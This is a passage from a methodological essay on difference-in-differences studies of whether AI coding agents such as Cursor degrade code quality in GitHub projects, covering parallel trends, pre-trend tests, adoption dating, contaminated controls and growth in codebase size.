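Neither study resolves the conflict between estimators, because both rely on imputation. Larsen and Moghaddam, who copied the Cursor design with their own data, got similar results from the two kinds of estimator. They estimated the change in the density of structural problems at −6.7% with imputation and −6.6% with Sun and Abraham's estimator. Their panel is more uniform, with a 13-month window for each project, and their main model has no covariates. This makes it more plausible that covariates or missing months caused the conflict in the Cursor data, but it can't prove it, because they studied a different outcome in 151 Java projects.

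Xu and colleagues come closest to an independent replication of the complexity result. They found that the cognitive complexity of Python functions rose by about 11%, which they describe as a quarter of the earlier estimate. Across all languages, cyclomatic complexity per function rose by 3% to 4%. The Cursor study also found an increase, but a per-function measure leaves out complexity that comes from having more functions. The two results would be consistent if adopters also had about 28% more functions than they would have had otherwise, since 1.11 × 1.28 is about 1.42. All the estimates for SonarQube warnings so far come from teams that include Agarwal, He and Vasilescu.

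## When would adopters and controls have diverged anyway?

Adopters and controls would have diverged without the agent if the reason for adopting it also affected the code. The repository studies provide some evidence of this, but it probably doesn't explain the whole estimated rise in complexity. The studies' main safeguard is the pre-trend test, which can easily miss a divergence large enough to distort the results.

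### Why teams adopt when they do

A team about to build a large feature or rewrite its program has more reason to try an agent than a team that fixes occasional bugs. Its code would have grown faster even without the agent, and so would the number of warnings. He and colleagues match adopters to controls that had grown at a similar rate before adoption, but their matching can't identify controls whose developers were also about to start a large feature or rewrite.

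In a sample of the Cursor adopters, new warnings about data-science code rose from 2.1 to 13.4 per repository per month after adoption, so some projects were probably writing a kind of code they had hardly written before. Perhaps the agent made that work possible, or perhaps the team had already planned it and wanted help. He et al. describe this as a convenience sample and make no causal claim from it.

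A new maintainer can also make adopters and controls diverge. Someone who joins a project may introduce Cursor in the same month that they start contributing a lot of code in a different style. The Cursor study controls for the number of contributors, but that number stays the same when a prolific developer replaces a cautious one.

Teams also change several tools and practices at once. Among the teams Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, for example, most of those with AI instructions wrote them in the month they adopted the agent or later. Some may also have changed their review rules or testing at the same time. Difference-in-differences estimates the combined effect of all these changes.

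Data from before adoption can't reveal other changes that begin at the same time as adoption. The econometrician Jonathan Roth gives the example of a state that raises its minimum wage and reforms unemployment insurance at the same time. Its employment may have moved in parallel with other states' until then, but the insurance reform would have made it diverge even without the higher minimum wage. He adds that a later recession can hit one group harder than the other. Similarly, a surge of interest in AI products could affect adopting repositories more than controls if more of the adopters build such products.

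### When selection does no harm

Teams don't have to adopt at random for parallel trends to hold. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which reasons for adopting are harmless. Write ω for whatever a team takes into account when it decides. Parallel trends holds for every decision rule that uses ω if, and only if,

E[ Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | ω ] = E[ Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) ].

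In words, knowing what the team knew would not help to predict how its code would have changed without the agent. If it would help, at least one decision rule breaks parallel trends, though not necessarily the one that teams actually follow. The condition becomes stricter as teams act on more information:

| What teams act on | What parallel trends then requires |
|---|---|
| Stable traits, such as ambition | These traits do not predict later growth |
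| Recent events in the project | On average, a recent rise or fall would have lasted, without growing or fading |
| The benefit they expect from the agent | Projects with more to gain would not have grown differently anyway |
| Anything at all, including future events | Every project would have changed by the same amount |

Ghanem and colleagues call the last row a "no-free-lunch" result. Researchers who assume nothing about why teams adopt have to assume that, without adoption, the outcome would change by the same amount in every repository. That is false for software, since warnings rise in some repositories while they fall in others. Researchers therefore need an argument about why these teams adopted, which they cannot get from a statistical test.

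Suppose teams tend to try Cursor after an unusually busy month. Commits would normally fall back to their usual level afterwards, so the condition would fail, and the estimate for commits would be too low if the baseline included the busy month. Warnings added during that month would mostly persist, which is closer to what the condition requires. But if the busy month began a longer growth phase, warnings would have kept rising even without Cursor, and the estimate for warnings would be too high.

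The parallel trends assumption is harder to defend when projects adopt an agent because they expect to benefit from it. An agent is most useful when there is a lot of new code to write, so the projects with the most to gain are often those that were about to expand.

Ghanem and colleagues also split the bias into two parts, one from information that teams had before adoption and one from events after it. Under a simple model, the first part is

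(ρ − 1) × (gap between adopters and controls before adoption),

where ρ is the fraction of a project's deviation from the average that would remain in the next period. If adopters start with 0.20 more log warnings than controls and ρ is 0.9, this part is only −0.02. Better matching makes it smaller by closing the initial gap. In data on an American job-training programme, where a randomised experiment provided the right answer, controlling for workers' characteristics reduced both the initial gap and the bias. The second part comes from plans and events that an initial comparison doesn't reveal, such as the rewrite that led a team to adopt. This is probably the greater danger in the repository studies.

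### Young projects grow faster in percentage terms

Parallel trends can also fail because of the scale on which researchers measure growth. If a young adopter starts with 100 warnings and an older control with 400, and each gains 10 a month without any effect from the agent, they have 160 and 460 after six months. Both gained 60 warnings, so a comparison of counts correctly estimates zero effect. But the adopter grew by 60% and the control by 15%, so a comparison of logarithms gives a false effect of +39% (1.60/1.15 = 1.39).

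The opposite error can occur if both projects would have grown by the same percentage. Comparing logarithms then gives the correct answer, but comparing counts can make the agent appear to have removed warnings, as in the first section's example.

Roth and Sant'Anna point out that theory often gives no reason to expect parallel trends on one scale rather than another. They propose a test of whether the assumption could hold on every scale. If it did, then without adoption, the share of adopters at each level of the outcome would have changed by the same amount as the share of controls. In their minimum-wage example for 2007 to 2015, this implied a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour, which is impossible. They found no such contradiction for 2010 to 2015, but this does not show that the scale is irrelevant. The same test would work for warning counts.

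The Cursor study uses logarithms, and its adopters were younger than its controls, at 496 days against 681 on average. For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose every project gains complexity at a constant rate from the day it begins, so that its total is proportional to its age. Between the middle of the six months before adoption and the middle of months 0 to 6, an adopter of average age would go from about 390 days old to 587, and its complexity would rise by 51%. A control of average age would go from 574 days to 772, and its complexity would rise by 34%. The comparison would therefore show a false effect of about 12% (1.51/1.34), or 0.115 in logarithms.

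That 12% is about a third of the estimated effect on complexity. It is only a guide to the possible size of the problem, because real projects don't grow at a constant rate and their ages vary widely around the averages. Matching more closely on age would be a simple way to reduce the problem.

### Signs of divergence before adoption

Agarwal and colleagues found the clearest sign of early divergence among projects that had used an AI editor before they adopted an agent. Two months before the first agent-written pull request, complexity in these projects was already significantly higher than the model predicted. It stayed roughly 15% to 62% above the predicted level through the sixth month after adoption. The 42.9% average increase for this group therefore probably includes some divergence that began before adoption, or the effect of agent use that began before the recorded date.

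Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the isolated early differences reflect systematic differences in average levels between adopters and controls. That explanation is incomplete, because the constant for each repository removes any permanent difference in level. A difference shows up in an event study only if the gap between the groups changed.

Chance could account for some of these results. If the analysis covered the same five earlier months as the Cursor study, six outcomes in two groups would give 60 coefficients, and about three would be significant at the 5% level even without divergence. But chance is a less convincing explanation for the complexity result, because that difference appeared before adoption and then persisted.

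Warnings were also elevated before adoption in the projects without AI instructions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found early differences in complexity that were small compared with the later effects.

The Cursor results look better, since only complexity under two-way fixed effects failed its pre-trend test, and only narrowly. He et al. plausibly attribute that failure to forbidden comparisons, but there may have been a small divergence that the tests under the other two methods missed.

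### What a passed test can miss

With noisy data, a study can pass its pre-trend test even when adopters and controls are steadily diverging. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) measured how serious this problem is in published economics.

He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading journals and could use the data from 12 of them. For each one, he calculated how steep a straight-line divergence would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time. The bias from such a divergence was often about as large as the effect the paper reported, and sometimes larger. He also considered divergences that the test would detect only half the time. In the worst case, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect 24% of the time.

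Suppose a study has one estimate before treatment and one after, both equally precise, and the treatment does nothing. If adopters and controls diverge at a steady rate, both estimates move away from zero by the same amount, in opposite directions. If the pre-treatment estimate is significant half the time, the post-treatment estimate is too, so the study finds a false effect 50% of the time instead of the 5% expected at the 5% significance level.

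Keeping only the studies that pass can make the bias worse. Let adopters gain 2 more warnings a month than controls, with no effect from the agent, and measure everything against the month before adoption:

| Warnings in the baseline month | Difference one month earlier | False effect one month later |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | −2 | +2 |
| 2 fewer, by chance | 0 | +4 |
| 2 more, by chance | −4 | 0 |

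When the baseline month happens to be low, the data look parallel and the false effect is largest. The false effect disappears if the baseline is high, but the study is then most likely to fail the test. In Roth's calculations, for divergences that the test detected half the time, keeping only the studies that passed increased the bias in the average effect by up to 48% and the bias in the first period by up to 103%.

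These figures do not carry over directly to the Cursor study because Roth examined tests of each month separately, whereas He and colleagues test all the months together. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess also show that the imputation estimate and its pre-trend test are uncorrelated when errors are independent and have equal variance, so passing the test adds no further bias under those conditions. But monthly measures of the same codebase are far from independent. Even without this added bias, the test can still miss the original divergence.

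A longer history before adoption usually helps. According to Development Impact, a World Bank blog, ten earlier periods are better than a few, partly because any difference in trends has more time to emerge. But Roth notes that extra periods add little if only recent events determine who gets the treatment. For example, if a project began a rewrite the week before it adopted an agent, two years of parallel growth would be weak evidence that it would have stayed parallel to its controls without the agent.

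### Kinks and jumps without an effect

*Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (Roth, 2024) shows that newer methods can produce a bend or jump at the adoption date in an event-study plot even when nothing changed then. Readers often look for such a break because it makes the agent seem a more likely cause than a gradual divergence.

He simulated 100 units, half of them treated at the same time, with no effect and a steady divergence throughout. The older regression showed a nearly straight line. Under the default settings, the cohort-by-month method showed a bend at treatment and imputation showed a jump. The next table applies his formulas to adopters that grow by 2 log points (about 2%) more a month than controls, with six months of data before adoption:

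| Months from adoption | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cohort-by-month, default in R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Imputation, default in Stata | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Imputation, Cursor study's formula | −6 | −4 | −2 | – | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The cohort-by-month row is flat and then rises because its software compares each month before adoption with the month preceding it, but compares every month from adoption onward with the last month before adoption. Someone who saw only a plot of that row might conclude that the agent had started a steady increase. The last row shows how the Cursor study's change of baseline can produce a jump, here from −2 to 7.

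Roth recommends using one baseline for every month in the cohort-by-month plot, which the software allows. For imputation, he suggests measuring all months against the average before treatment, or putting the earlier and later estimates on separate plots. The post-adoption estimates remain valid if parallel trends holds, but a break in the default plots is not good evidence that it does.

### How much drift would erase the estimate?

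Suppose that, without Cursor, adopters' log complexity would have risen by d more per month than the controls'. The average event time of months 0 to 6 is 3. If the baseline is two months before adoption, as in the cohort-by-month estimates, the comparison covers 3 − (−2) = 5 months of drift, so the bias is 5d. If the baseline is the average of the six months before adoption, its average event time is −3.5, so the bias is 6.5d.

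Imputation uses every available month before adoption. The panel begins in January 2024, so a project that adopted in March 2025 could have 14 such months, which would make the bias 10.5d.

| Baseline | Bias | Drift that would produce 0.348 | Extra growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month −2 | 5d | 0.070 | 7.2% |
| Average of months −6 to −1 | 6.5d | 0.054 | 5.5% |
| Average of months −14 to −1 | 10.5d | 0.033 | 3.4% |

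With six earlier months, then, the whole imputation estimate for complexity would be spurious if adopters' complexity had been growing 5.5% a month faster than the controls' anyway. Over a year, that would nearly double their complexity relative to the controls'. Some young projects grow that fast, but that is a large average difference between matched groups. The age gap in the earlier example produces a drift of about 1.8% a month.

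The pre-trend test would probably have detected a steady drift of 5.5% a month, which adds up to 0.27 between months −6 and −1. If the standard error of that comparison were 0.05, about the same as for the overall complexity estimate, 0.27 would be more than five standard errors. A drift of 2% a month would add up to 0.10, or two standard errors, and a test of that one comparison would detect it only about half the time. That smaller drift would still create a bias of 0.13, more than a third of the estimate. The standard error for a single month may well be larger than 0.05, which would make the test weaker.

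Drift may also be one reason why imputation gives an increase in complexity and the cohort-by-month method doesn't. But with six earlier months, their biases differ by only 1.5d, so even the drift of 0.054 that would erase the imputation estimate would account for 0.08 of the 0.387 gap between them. With 14 earlier months, a smaller drift would erase the estimate, but it would separate the methods more and account for 0.18 of the gap.

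Any correction for drift has to apply to both estimates. With 14 earlier months, a drift of 0.070 would make the two methods agree. Both would then imply that Cursor had reduced complexity by about 32%, which is hard to believe. Steady drift may explain part of the disagreement, but something else must explain much of it.

A sudden change shortly before adoption would make the methods' estimates differ more. Suppose a team starts a new feature that permanently raises log complexity by 0.10 in month −2. The cohort-by-month estimate has no bias because its baseline already includes the rise. The imputation estimate has a bias of 0.067 because its six-month average includes the rise in only two months. Agarwal and colleagues found elevated complexity from month −2, though in a different set of projects. But to explain the entire gap in the Cursor study, the rise in log complexity would have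 to be 0.58, or 79%, and the pre-trend test would probably detect a rise that large.

### Bounds on the divergence

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how much divergence would overturn the result. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) replaces the assumption of parallel trends with a limit on how far the groups could have diverged. This gives a range of possible effects instead of one estimate.

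One version limits the divergence after adoption to a multiple of what happened before. Write δₜ for the gap that would have existed in month t without the agent, relative to the baseline month. For each step from the baseline month onwards, moderndid's *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis* gives the restriction as

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (largest monthly change in the gap before adoption).

With M̄ = 1, a monthly change after adoption can be no larger than the largest one before adoption, and with M̄ = 2, it can be up to twice that size. Researchers increase M̄ until the confidence interval includes zero, and they call that value of M̄ the breakdown value.

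The documentation for HonestDiD, the software for this method, uses the effect of a US Medicaid expansion on health-insurance coverage as an example. The interval for the first year runs from 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points with M̄ = 1 and from −0.1 to 8.8 with M̄ = 2. The breakdown value is therefore just under 2, which means the effect remains significant unless the later divergence was almost twice as fast as the worst one before the expansion.

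He and colleagues do not report such bounds, but a simplified calculation shows what they would depend on. Suppose an event study that measured every month against month −1 also gave an average complexity effect of 0.348, and let m be the largest monthly change in the gap before adoption. With M̄ = 1, the gap could diverge by up to m in month 0, 2m in month 1 and so on up to 7m in month 6, an average of 4m. Ignoring sampling error, an effect of zero would be possible if m were at least 0.087, a change of about 9% in one month. Monthly code measures are noisy, so a change of several per cent might appear by chance. The actual method allows for this uncertainty, which widens the range.

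The other version extends any earlier trend in the gap between adopters and controls in a straight line and lets the monthly slope change by at most M from one month to the next. If the groups were perfectly parallel before adoption, the gap could grow by M in the first month, 2M in the second and 3M in the third. By month 6 it could reach 28M, and its average over months 0 to 6 could be 12M. An M of 0.029 would therefore be enough to erase the 0.348 estimate. For that to happen, adopters' extra growth would have to increase by about 3 percentage points every month, which might occur in a project entering a rapid expansion but seems too much for the average adopter.

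Researchers cannot apply this method directly to the published Cursor plots, because the estimates before and after adoption have different baselines. Roth warns that doing so can give misleading bounds, and HonestDiD's function for cohort-by-month results stops with an error unless all months share one baseline. Roth points to recent work by Ziyi Liu on adapting the method to imputation.

Under either restriction, the estimates for later months are the least certain. If M is 0.01, the possible error is 0.01 in the adoption month but 0.28 six months later. A delayed decline in quality would appear mainly in those months, so a study needs much stronger evidence of parallel trends to measure it than to measure an immediate jump in output.

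## How well is the adoption date known, and has the control group really never adopted?

All these estimates count months from a recorded adoption date and compare adopters with projects that show no trace of the agent. But developers can use an agent for weeks before it leaves a trace in the repository, and some developers' use never leaves one. A wrong date can hide a delayed decline in quality or make one appear where none occurred, and undetected use among the controls usually makes the agent's effect look smaller.

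### What each trace misses

| Trace | What it misses | The date is too late if | The date is too early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file | Teams that never commit one | Developers use the agent first and write instructions for it later | The file comes with a project template and nobody uses the agent yet |
| Agent's first pull request | Agents that commit directly | The team first ran an agent on its own computers | Nobody merges the pull request |
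| Co-author line in a commit message | Agents that don't sign their work, and developers who turn signing off | Signing was off at first | Rarely, since the line comes with an actual change |

Adoption dates based on settings files are probably too late more often than too early. In the pull-request panel that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues re-analysed, only about 4% of the projects with AI instructions had committed any before the month of their first agent-written pull request. For nearly all the others, those files would have given the same adoption date or a later one. The earliest dates in the Cursor study also look doubtful. Cursor introduced its rule files in mid-2024, according to He and colleagues, but their recorded adoptions begin in January 2024. At most about two dozen adopters have dates before August 2024, so this hardly affects the results.

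Adoption dates based on pull requests depend on how far back the records go. AIDev, the dataset that Agarwal and colleagues started from, begins in December 2024, so a project that had used an agent since the spring would have been dated many months late. They therefore searched all pull requests back to January 2024 and found some that were missing from AIDev or misclassified in it.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the census of 180 million repositories, compared its commit records with AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories and recovered only 37 of them. One possible reason is that co-author lines can disappear when a maintainer squashes a pull request, which merges all its commits into one. The number of commits found also depends on how researchers search. Looking for Claude's own account as the commit author finds 28,154 of the 850,157 Claude Code commits in the census, or 3.3%.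 Nearly all the rest turn up only in a search of the commit messages.

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) combined these traces for 128,018 active GitHub projects, of which 28,418 showed some sign of a coding agent by February 2026. Searching for visible files alone would have found 45% of those projects, while searching commits and pull requests would have found 79%. Another 2,606 projects appeared in the files search only because their Git ignore rules listed an agent's files, which suggests that somebody had the files but chose not to share them.

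False positives are much less common. For Robbes and colleagues, two people checked about 400 examples of each type of trace. They found no clear false positives among the files, 2% among the commits and one among 398 pull requests, plus some borderline cases. The true rates may be higher, because every example came from a project that had both agent files and agent commits. The census did not have that restriction, and 92% of a sample of its configuration files were judged genuine. Its searches by author name were less accurate, partly because some human developers are named Claude.

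These checks establish whether a trace is real, but not how long the team had already been using the agent. Robbes and colleagues and Larsen and Moghaddam both take the earliest trace of any kind as the adoption date. This makes the date less likely to be too late, but a single false trace can make it too early. Larsen and Moghaddam reduce that risk by checking the contents of ambiguous files such as AGENTS.md.

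### What a date two months late does

Suppose a team starts using an agent in month 5, but doesn't commit the settings file until month 7. The table shows how many more warnings the project has than it would have had without the agent. In one version the agent adds 30 warnings at once, and in the other its effect grows.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
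| Months from recorded adoption | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Immediate effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Growing effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Months 5 and 6 now count as untreated. The imputation baseline is the average of months 1 to 6, so if the effect is immediate, the baseline is 10 warnings too high and the estimate is 20 instead of 30. In that case, the cohort-by-month method estimates 30 − 30 = 0, because its baseline is month 6 alone.

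The agent caused the whole change, but an event study measured against month 6 would show −30 in months 1 to 4 and 0 in month 5. This looks like a pre-trend because the adopter seems to move away from its controls before it adopts.

With the growing effect, imputation gives 25 extra warnings for month 7 and 35 for month 8, an average of 30. That is below the true average of 35 for those two months, but above the true average of 25 for all four months of use, because the late date leaves out the two smallest effects. The plot would also make the gradual increase look more sudden, showing a jump of 25 warnings in the recorded first month of use, although the agent added only 10 in its actual first month.

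Conversely, an adoption date that is too early makes an immediate cost look delayed. If somebody committed the file in month 3 but the immediate effect began in month 5, the plot would show no effect for two months and then a jump of 30. The average over months 3 to 8 would be 20.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that their remaining errors mostly add noise to the dates and probably pull the estimates towards zero. That is reasonable but not guaranteed. In *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025) show that misdating can bias the two-way fixed effects estimate in either direction, even if the treatment has the same effect everywhere. They also find bias in methods designed for staggered adoption. Late dates also create a one-sided error, because they put treated months into the baseline but never put untreated months among the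 treated ones.

Adoption dates recorded too late could explain part of the disagreement between estimators in the Cursor study, since they reduce the cohort-by-month estimate more than the imputation estimate. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the rise before the recorded date would have to be so large that the pre-trend test would probably detect it, as with the sudden change in the previous section. The burst of new code in the recorded month also suggests that many dates are roughly right, although that month would look active anyway because it is identified by a commit.

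### Telling a late date from a real divergence

Augustin and colleagues propose a two-step test. The first step checks whether outcomes moved in parallel for units that have not yet switched and units that never do. If they did, the second step compares units about to switch with units that switch later. A gap that opens only in the last periods before the recorded date suggests that the treatment, or a reaction to it, began early.

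They tried this on Indonesian schools that introduced computer-based exams to prevent cheating. They estimate that about 15% of the schools concerned reacted before the recorded switch in 2018, and up to 30% in 2019. But their tests also showed some divergence just before the early reactions in at least one cohort, so the two problems were hard to separate even there.

Unrecorded early use of an AI tool would be hard to distinguish from other causes of a rise in warnings before adoption. A team that starts using Cursor privately in May and a team that hires a prolific developer in May could have the same rise before both commit a settings file in July. In projects that had an AI editor before their first agent-written pull request, complexity was already elevated two months before that pull request. Those editors (Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf) could run agents themselves, so some of this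 apparent pre-trend may be the effect of agent use before the recorded adoption date.

### Anticipation and the month before adoption

Economists call it anticipation when a treatment changes outcomes before its official start. For example, a team that expects to have an agent next month may postpone a tedious clean-up and have more warnings in the meantime. The same problem arises when a developer tries Cursor for a few weeks before committing its settings file. He et al. therefore leave the month before adoption out of their pre-trend tests, but they keep its data in the imputation baseline.

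If the adoption date in the example were only one month late, one of the six baseline months would contain the extra 30 warnings. That would make the imputation baseline 5 warnings too high and lower the estimate from 30 to 25. The cohort-by-month estimate would still be correct with the Cursor study's settings, which move its baseline back to month −2.

Researchers could protect the imputation estimate in a similar way. They would count the last two months before the recorded date as treated when they fit the model, then leave those months out when they average the effects. The baseline in the table would then be months 1 to 4, and the estimate would again be 30. The estimate would be somewhat less precise because the baseline has fewer months, and the adjustment doesn't help when the recorded date is more than two months late.

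### Choosing adopters by what happened next

The Cursor study included only projects that had at least ten stars when the researchers collected the data in April 2025, after all the adopters had adopted. A project that had four stars when it adopted in October could therefore enter the sample only if it grew to at least ten by April. Selecting projects this way can make adoption look like the cause of that growth.

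The controls had to meet the same requirement, which should remove part of the bias. More than two-thirds of the adopters started in the first three months of 2025, which also left little time for such selection. But a quarter of the adopters had 20 stars or fewer at collection, so some may well have crossed the threshold after adopting. GH Archive records when projects receive stars, so researchers could apply the threshold to star counts from the month before adoption.

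The search for settings files has a similar weakness because it found only files that were on GitHub in March 2025. A team that tried Cursor in September and deleted its file by January would be missing from the adopters and could have become a control. He and colleagues say they rarely saw anyone remove a file, but their search would have missed teams that did so before March.

Agarwal and colleagues' minimum of ten agent-written pull requests is much more selective. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 2,361 popular repositories with pull requests from Copilot, Codex or Claude Code and found that the median repository had only one or two in three months. At that rate, reaching ten would take 15 to 30 months. Most of Agarwal and colleagues' adopters started between April and July 2025 and had to reach ten by November, so they were unusually heavy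 users or unusually busy projects.

This can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose the agent has no effect on warnings. After adoption, half the projects have a busy period and gain 20% more warnings, while the other half are quiet and gain none. The controls have the same mix of busy and quiet projects, so they gain 10% on average. If only the busy adopters reach ten agent-written pull requests, the study compares 20% with 10% and attributes the difference to the agent.

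Whether a project belongs to the group for which the agent was the first AI tool also depends on what it did after adopting the agent. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects that showed no trace of an AI editor at any point in the study, which excludes teams that liked the agent and then added Cursor.

Projects are labeled "never-adopters" if they haven't adopted an agent by the end of the study, so the control group is selected partly on what happens later. If projects tend to adopt agents when they start to grow, the never-adopters will disproportionately be projects that didn't grow. Their warnings would rise more slowly than the adopters' would have without agents, making the agent's effect look too large. Adding later adopters as controls reduces this bias, because it brings in the quiet months of projects that went on to grow, but doesn't eliminate it.

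### When the controls use AI too

Let c be the share of controls that use an equivalent agent without the researchers knowing. If these controls start at the same time as the adopters and the agent has the same effect β on them, the controls' average change includes cβ. Difference-in-differences subtracts it:

estimate = β − cβ = (1 − c)β

Dividing the estimate by 1 − c therefore recovers β. Larsen and Moghaddam found AI markers in eight of their 90 matched controls, so c is 0.089. Their estimate for the density of structural problems was −0.0698 in logarithms, and

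−0.0698 / (1 − 0.089) = −0.0766,

which changes the result from −6.7% to −7.4%. With c at 0.3, it would be −9.5%.

Researchers can drop controls with visible markers or count them as adopters from their own start dates, so they don't need the formula for those. The formula is more useful for controls whose AI use is invisible, but then researchers have to guess c. Robbes and colleagues make such a guess by assuming that commit searches miss agents as often in projects without agent files as in projects with them. Their figures imply that about 8% of the projects with no trace of an agent were using one in February 2026. They call this a very rough approximation.

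The correction depends on several conditions that may not hold:

- **The controls start when the adopters do.** If a control used an agent throughout the study and its effect had already levelled off, the effect drops out of the control's change, and the correction overshoots. If the effect was still growing, the comparison subtracts that growth, as in the forbidden comparisons between early and late adopters.
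- **The tools have the same effect.** If the controls use a tool with effect γ, the estimate is β − cγ. Autocomplete that adds no warnings would leave the estimate unchanged, however many controls used it.
- **All the adopters use the agent.** If only a share a of them do, the estimate is (a − c)β. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.1, it is 70% of the true effect, but dividing by 1 − c assumes that it is 90%.
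- **Nothing else is wrong with the comparison.** Dividing by 1 − c also enlarges any bias from diverging trends, along with the standard error.

A rising c is a particular problem for a study of delayed costs because it can make a constant effect appear to fade. If the agent has a constant effect of 0.30 and c rises from 5% in the adoption month to 35% six months later, the estimates would fall from 0.285 to 0.195. Dividing every month's estimate by the same average would not remove this false decline.

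The possible traces of other AI tools in 382 Cursor adopters affect what the estimate measures. If a project already used Copilot, the estimate measures the effect of adding Cursor to it. If a project started using Claude Code after Cursor, the estimated effect of Cursor includes the effect of Claude Code. These 382 projects can't be used to estimate c, because c describes the controls.

He and colleagues therefore interpret their results as the effect of systematic Cursor use compared with the ordinary practice of the time, which already included autocomplete and chatbots, rather than with no AI at all. This comparison is useful to a team deciding whether to add Cursor, but the effect it measures changes as ordinary practice changes. A small estimate could mean either that agents do little harm or that the control group uses them too.

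According to *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022), when treatment labels are wrong, the estimate combines effects in correctly and incorrectly labelled groups and may have no clear causal meaning, even under parallel trends. For instance, if Cursor raises log warnings by 0.20 in the adopters, and 40% of the controls use another agent that raises theirs by 0.50, the estimate is 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.50 = 0, even though both agents increase warnings.

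### "Adopting Cursor" changed during the study

Because Cursor's agent mode arrived in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025, the same number of months since adoption can mean different things in different cohorts:

| Adopted in | Months from adoption until agent mode existed | Months until it was the default |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 3 | 6 |
| November 2024 | 0 | 3 |
| February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

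If only agent mode harmed the code, and did so immediately, projects that adopted in August 2024 would show no effect at first and then a rise in warnings after three to six months. This would look exactly like delayed harm. Plotting the effect by calendar month as well as by months since adoption would help distinguish the immediate effect of agent mode from a delayed effect of adoption. If warnings rose in every early cohort in February 2025, the new default would be a better explanation than gradual decay.

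The slightly weaker quality effects among later Cursor adopters may partly reflect a shorter follow-up. The 166 projects that adopted before agent mode average 7.6 months of data from adoption onwards, compared with 5.1 for the 635 later adopters. If the effect grows with time since adoption, the later group would show a smaller average effect even if the tool had not changed.

The underlying language models changed too, and developers could choose between models from several companies. He et al. see this variety as a strength because the average effect reflects how people used Cursor in practice. The average is also specific to the period studied.

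### Fewer projects without agents

Projects that can serve as controls are quickly becoming scarcer. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (June 2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues estimated that 72% to 76% of projects created after August 2025 used coding agents, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects. By the same rough method as before, about 15% of the new projects with no visible trace of an agent were using one anyway, compared with about 9% of the older ones. Controls would therefore be harder to find among new projects, and more of them would be using agents undetected.

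The projects still without agents are also less like the adopters. In the February 2026 data, 25% of the projects in the top tenth for pull requests had agent files or references to them, compared with 7% in the bottom tenth. Adoption was about three times as common among the youngest tenth of projects as among the oldest. Researchers have fewer and fewer young, busy projects without an agent to use as controls, and the maintainers of those projects may have unusual reasons for not adopting one.

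Many new adopters cannot be included in the comparison because they have little or no history from before adoption. In the census, 19 of the 28 projects that used the agent OpenHands had adopted it within 30 days of starting. As more projects begin with an agent, difference-in-differences will cover a smaller and older portion of software projects.

Projects that adopt later can serve as controls until they do, but they run out in the later months, when a delayed drop in quality would appear. Researchers could instead use data from 2024 and 2025, when many projects had no agents, but the results would describe the agents of that time.

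## Do more warnings and higher complexity mean worse code, or only more code?

The Cursor study totals warnings and complexity over the whole codebase, so both can rise simply because the codebase grows. A 30% rise in warnings therefore would not show that agents write worse code, even if the adoption dates are correct and parallel trends hold. Growth probably accounts for most of the rise in warnings, but complexity seems to have risen somewhat more than growth explains.

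### One burst of code, a lasting rise in warnings

Economists distinguish a stock, which is measured at one moment, from a flow, which is measured over a period. The lines and warnings in a codebase are stocks, and the lines developers add each month are a flow. A brief increase in a flow can permanently raise a stock.

Suppose a project has 10,000 lines of code, with 10 warnings per 1,000 lines, and grows by 500 lines a month. In its first month with an agent, it adds 3,000 extra lines with the same rate of warnings, then returns to its usual pace.

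| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added, no burst | – | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Lines added, burst | – | 3,500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Warnings, no burst | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 130 |
| Warnings, burst | 100 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 160 |
| Warnings per 1,000 lines, burst | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After six months the project has 160 warnings instead of 130, although its code is no worse per line. An event study would show output jumping for one month and warnings staying high, as in the Cursor data. A lasting rise in warnings is therefore weak evidence that code quality is declining. A percentage gap in warnings that kept widening after output returned to normal would be better evidence, because the gap shrinks when quality is constant. In this example, it falls from 29% in month 1 to 23% in month 6.

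The burst of added code that He and colleagues found may have been large enough to produce the whole rise in warnings. If a project normally adds 10% of its starting size each month and deletes nothing, adding 281.3% more lines than usual in the first month and 48.4% more in the second would make it about 27% larger than it would otherwise have been. If warnings per line stayed constant, it would also have about 27% more warnings, close to the estimated 30.3%. But a project that normally adds 2% a month would be only about 6% larger, and the first-month estimate is unreliable.

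The public data could settle this question because the panel records each codebase's size, although He and colleagues report effects on five other outcomes and not on size. With warnings and lines of code both in logarithms, subtracting the effect on lines from the effect on warnings gives the effect on warnings per line, provided that both estimates use the same repositories and months and neither controls for size.

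### Totals, densities and scores per function

A density divides a total by the number of lines, and a per-function score divides it by the number of functions. Each responds differently to the same change:

| Change in the project | Total complexity | Per 1,000 lines | Per function |
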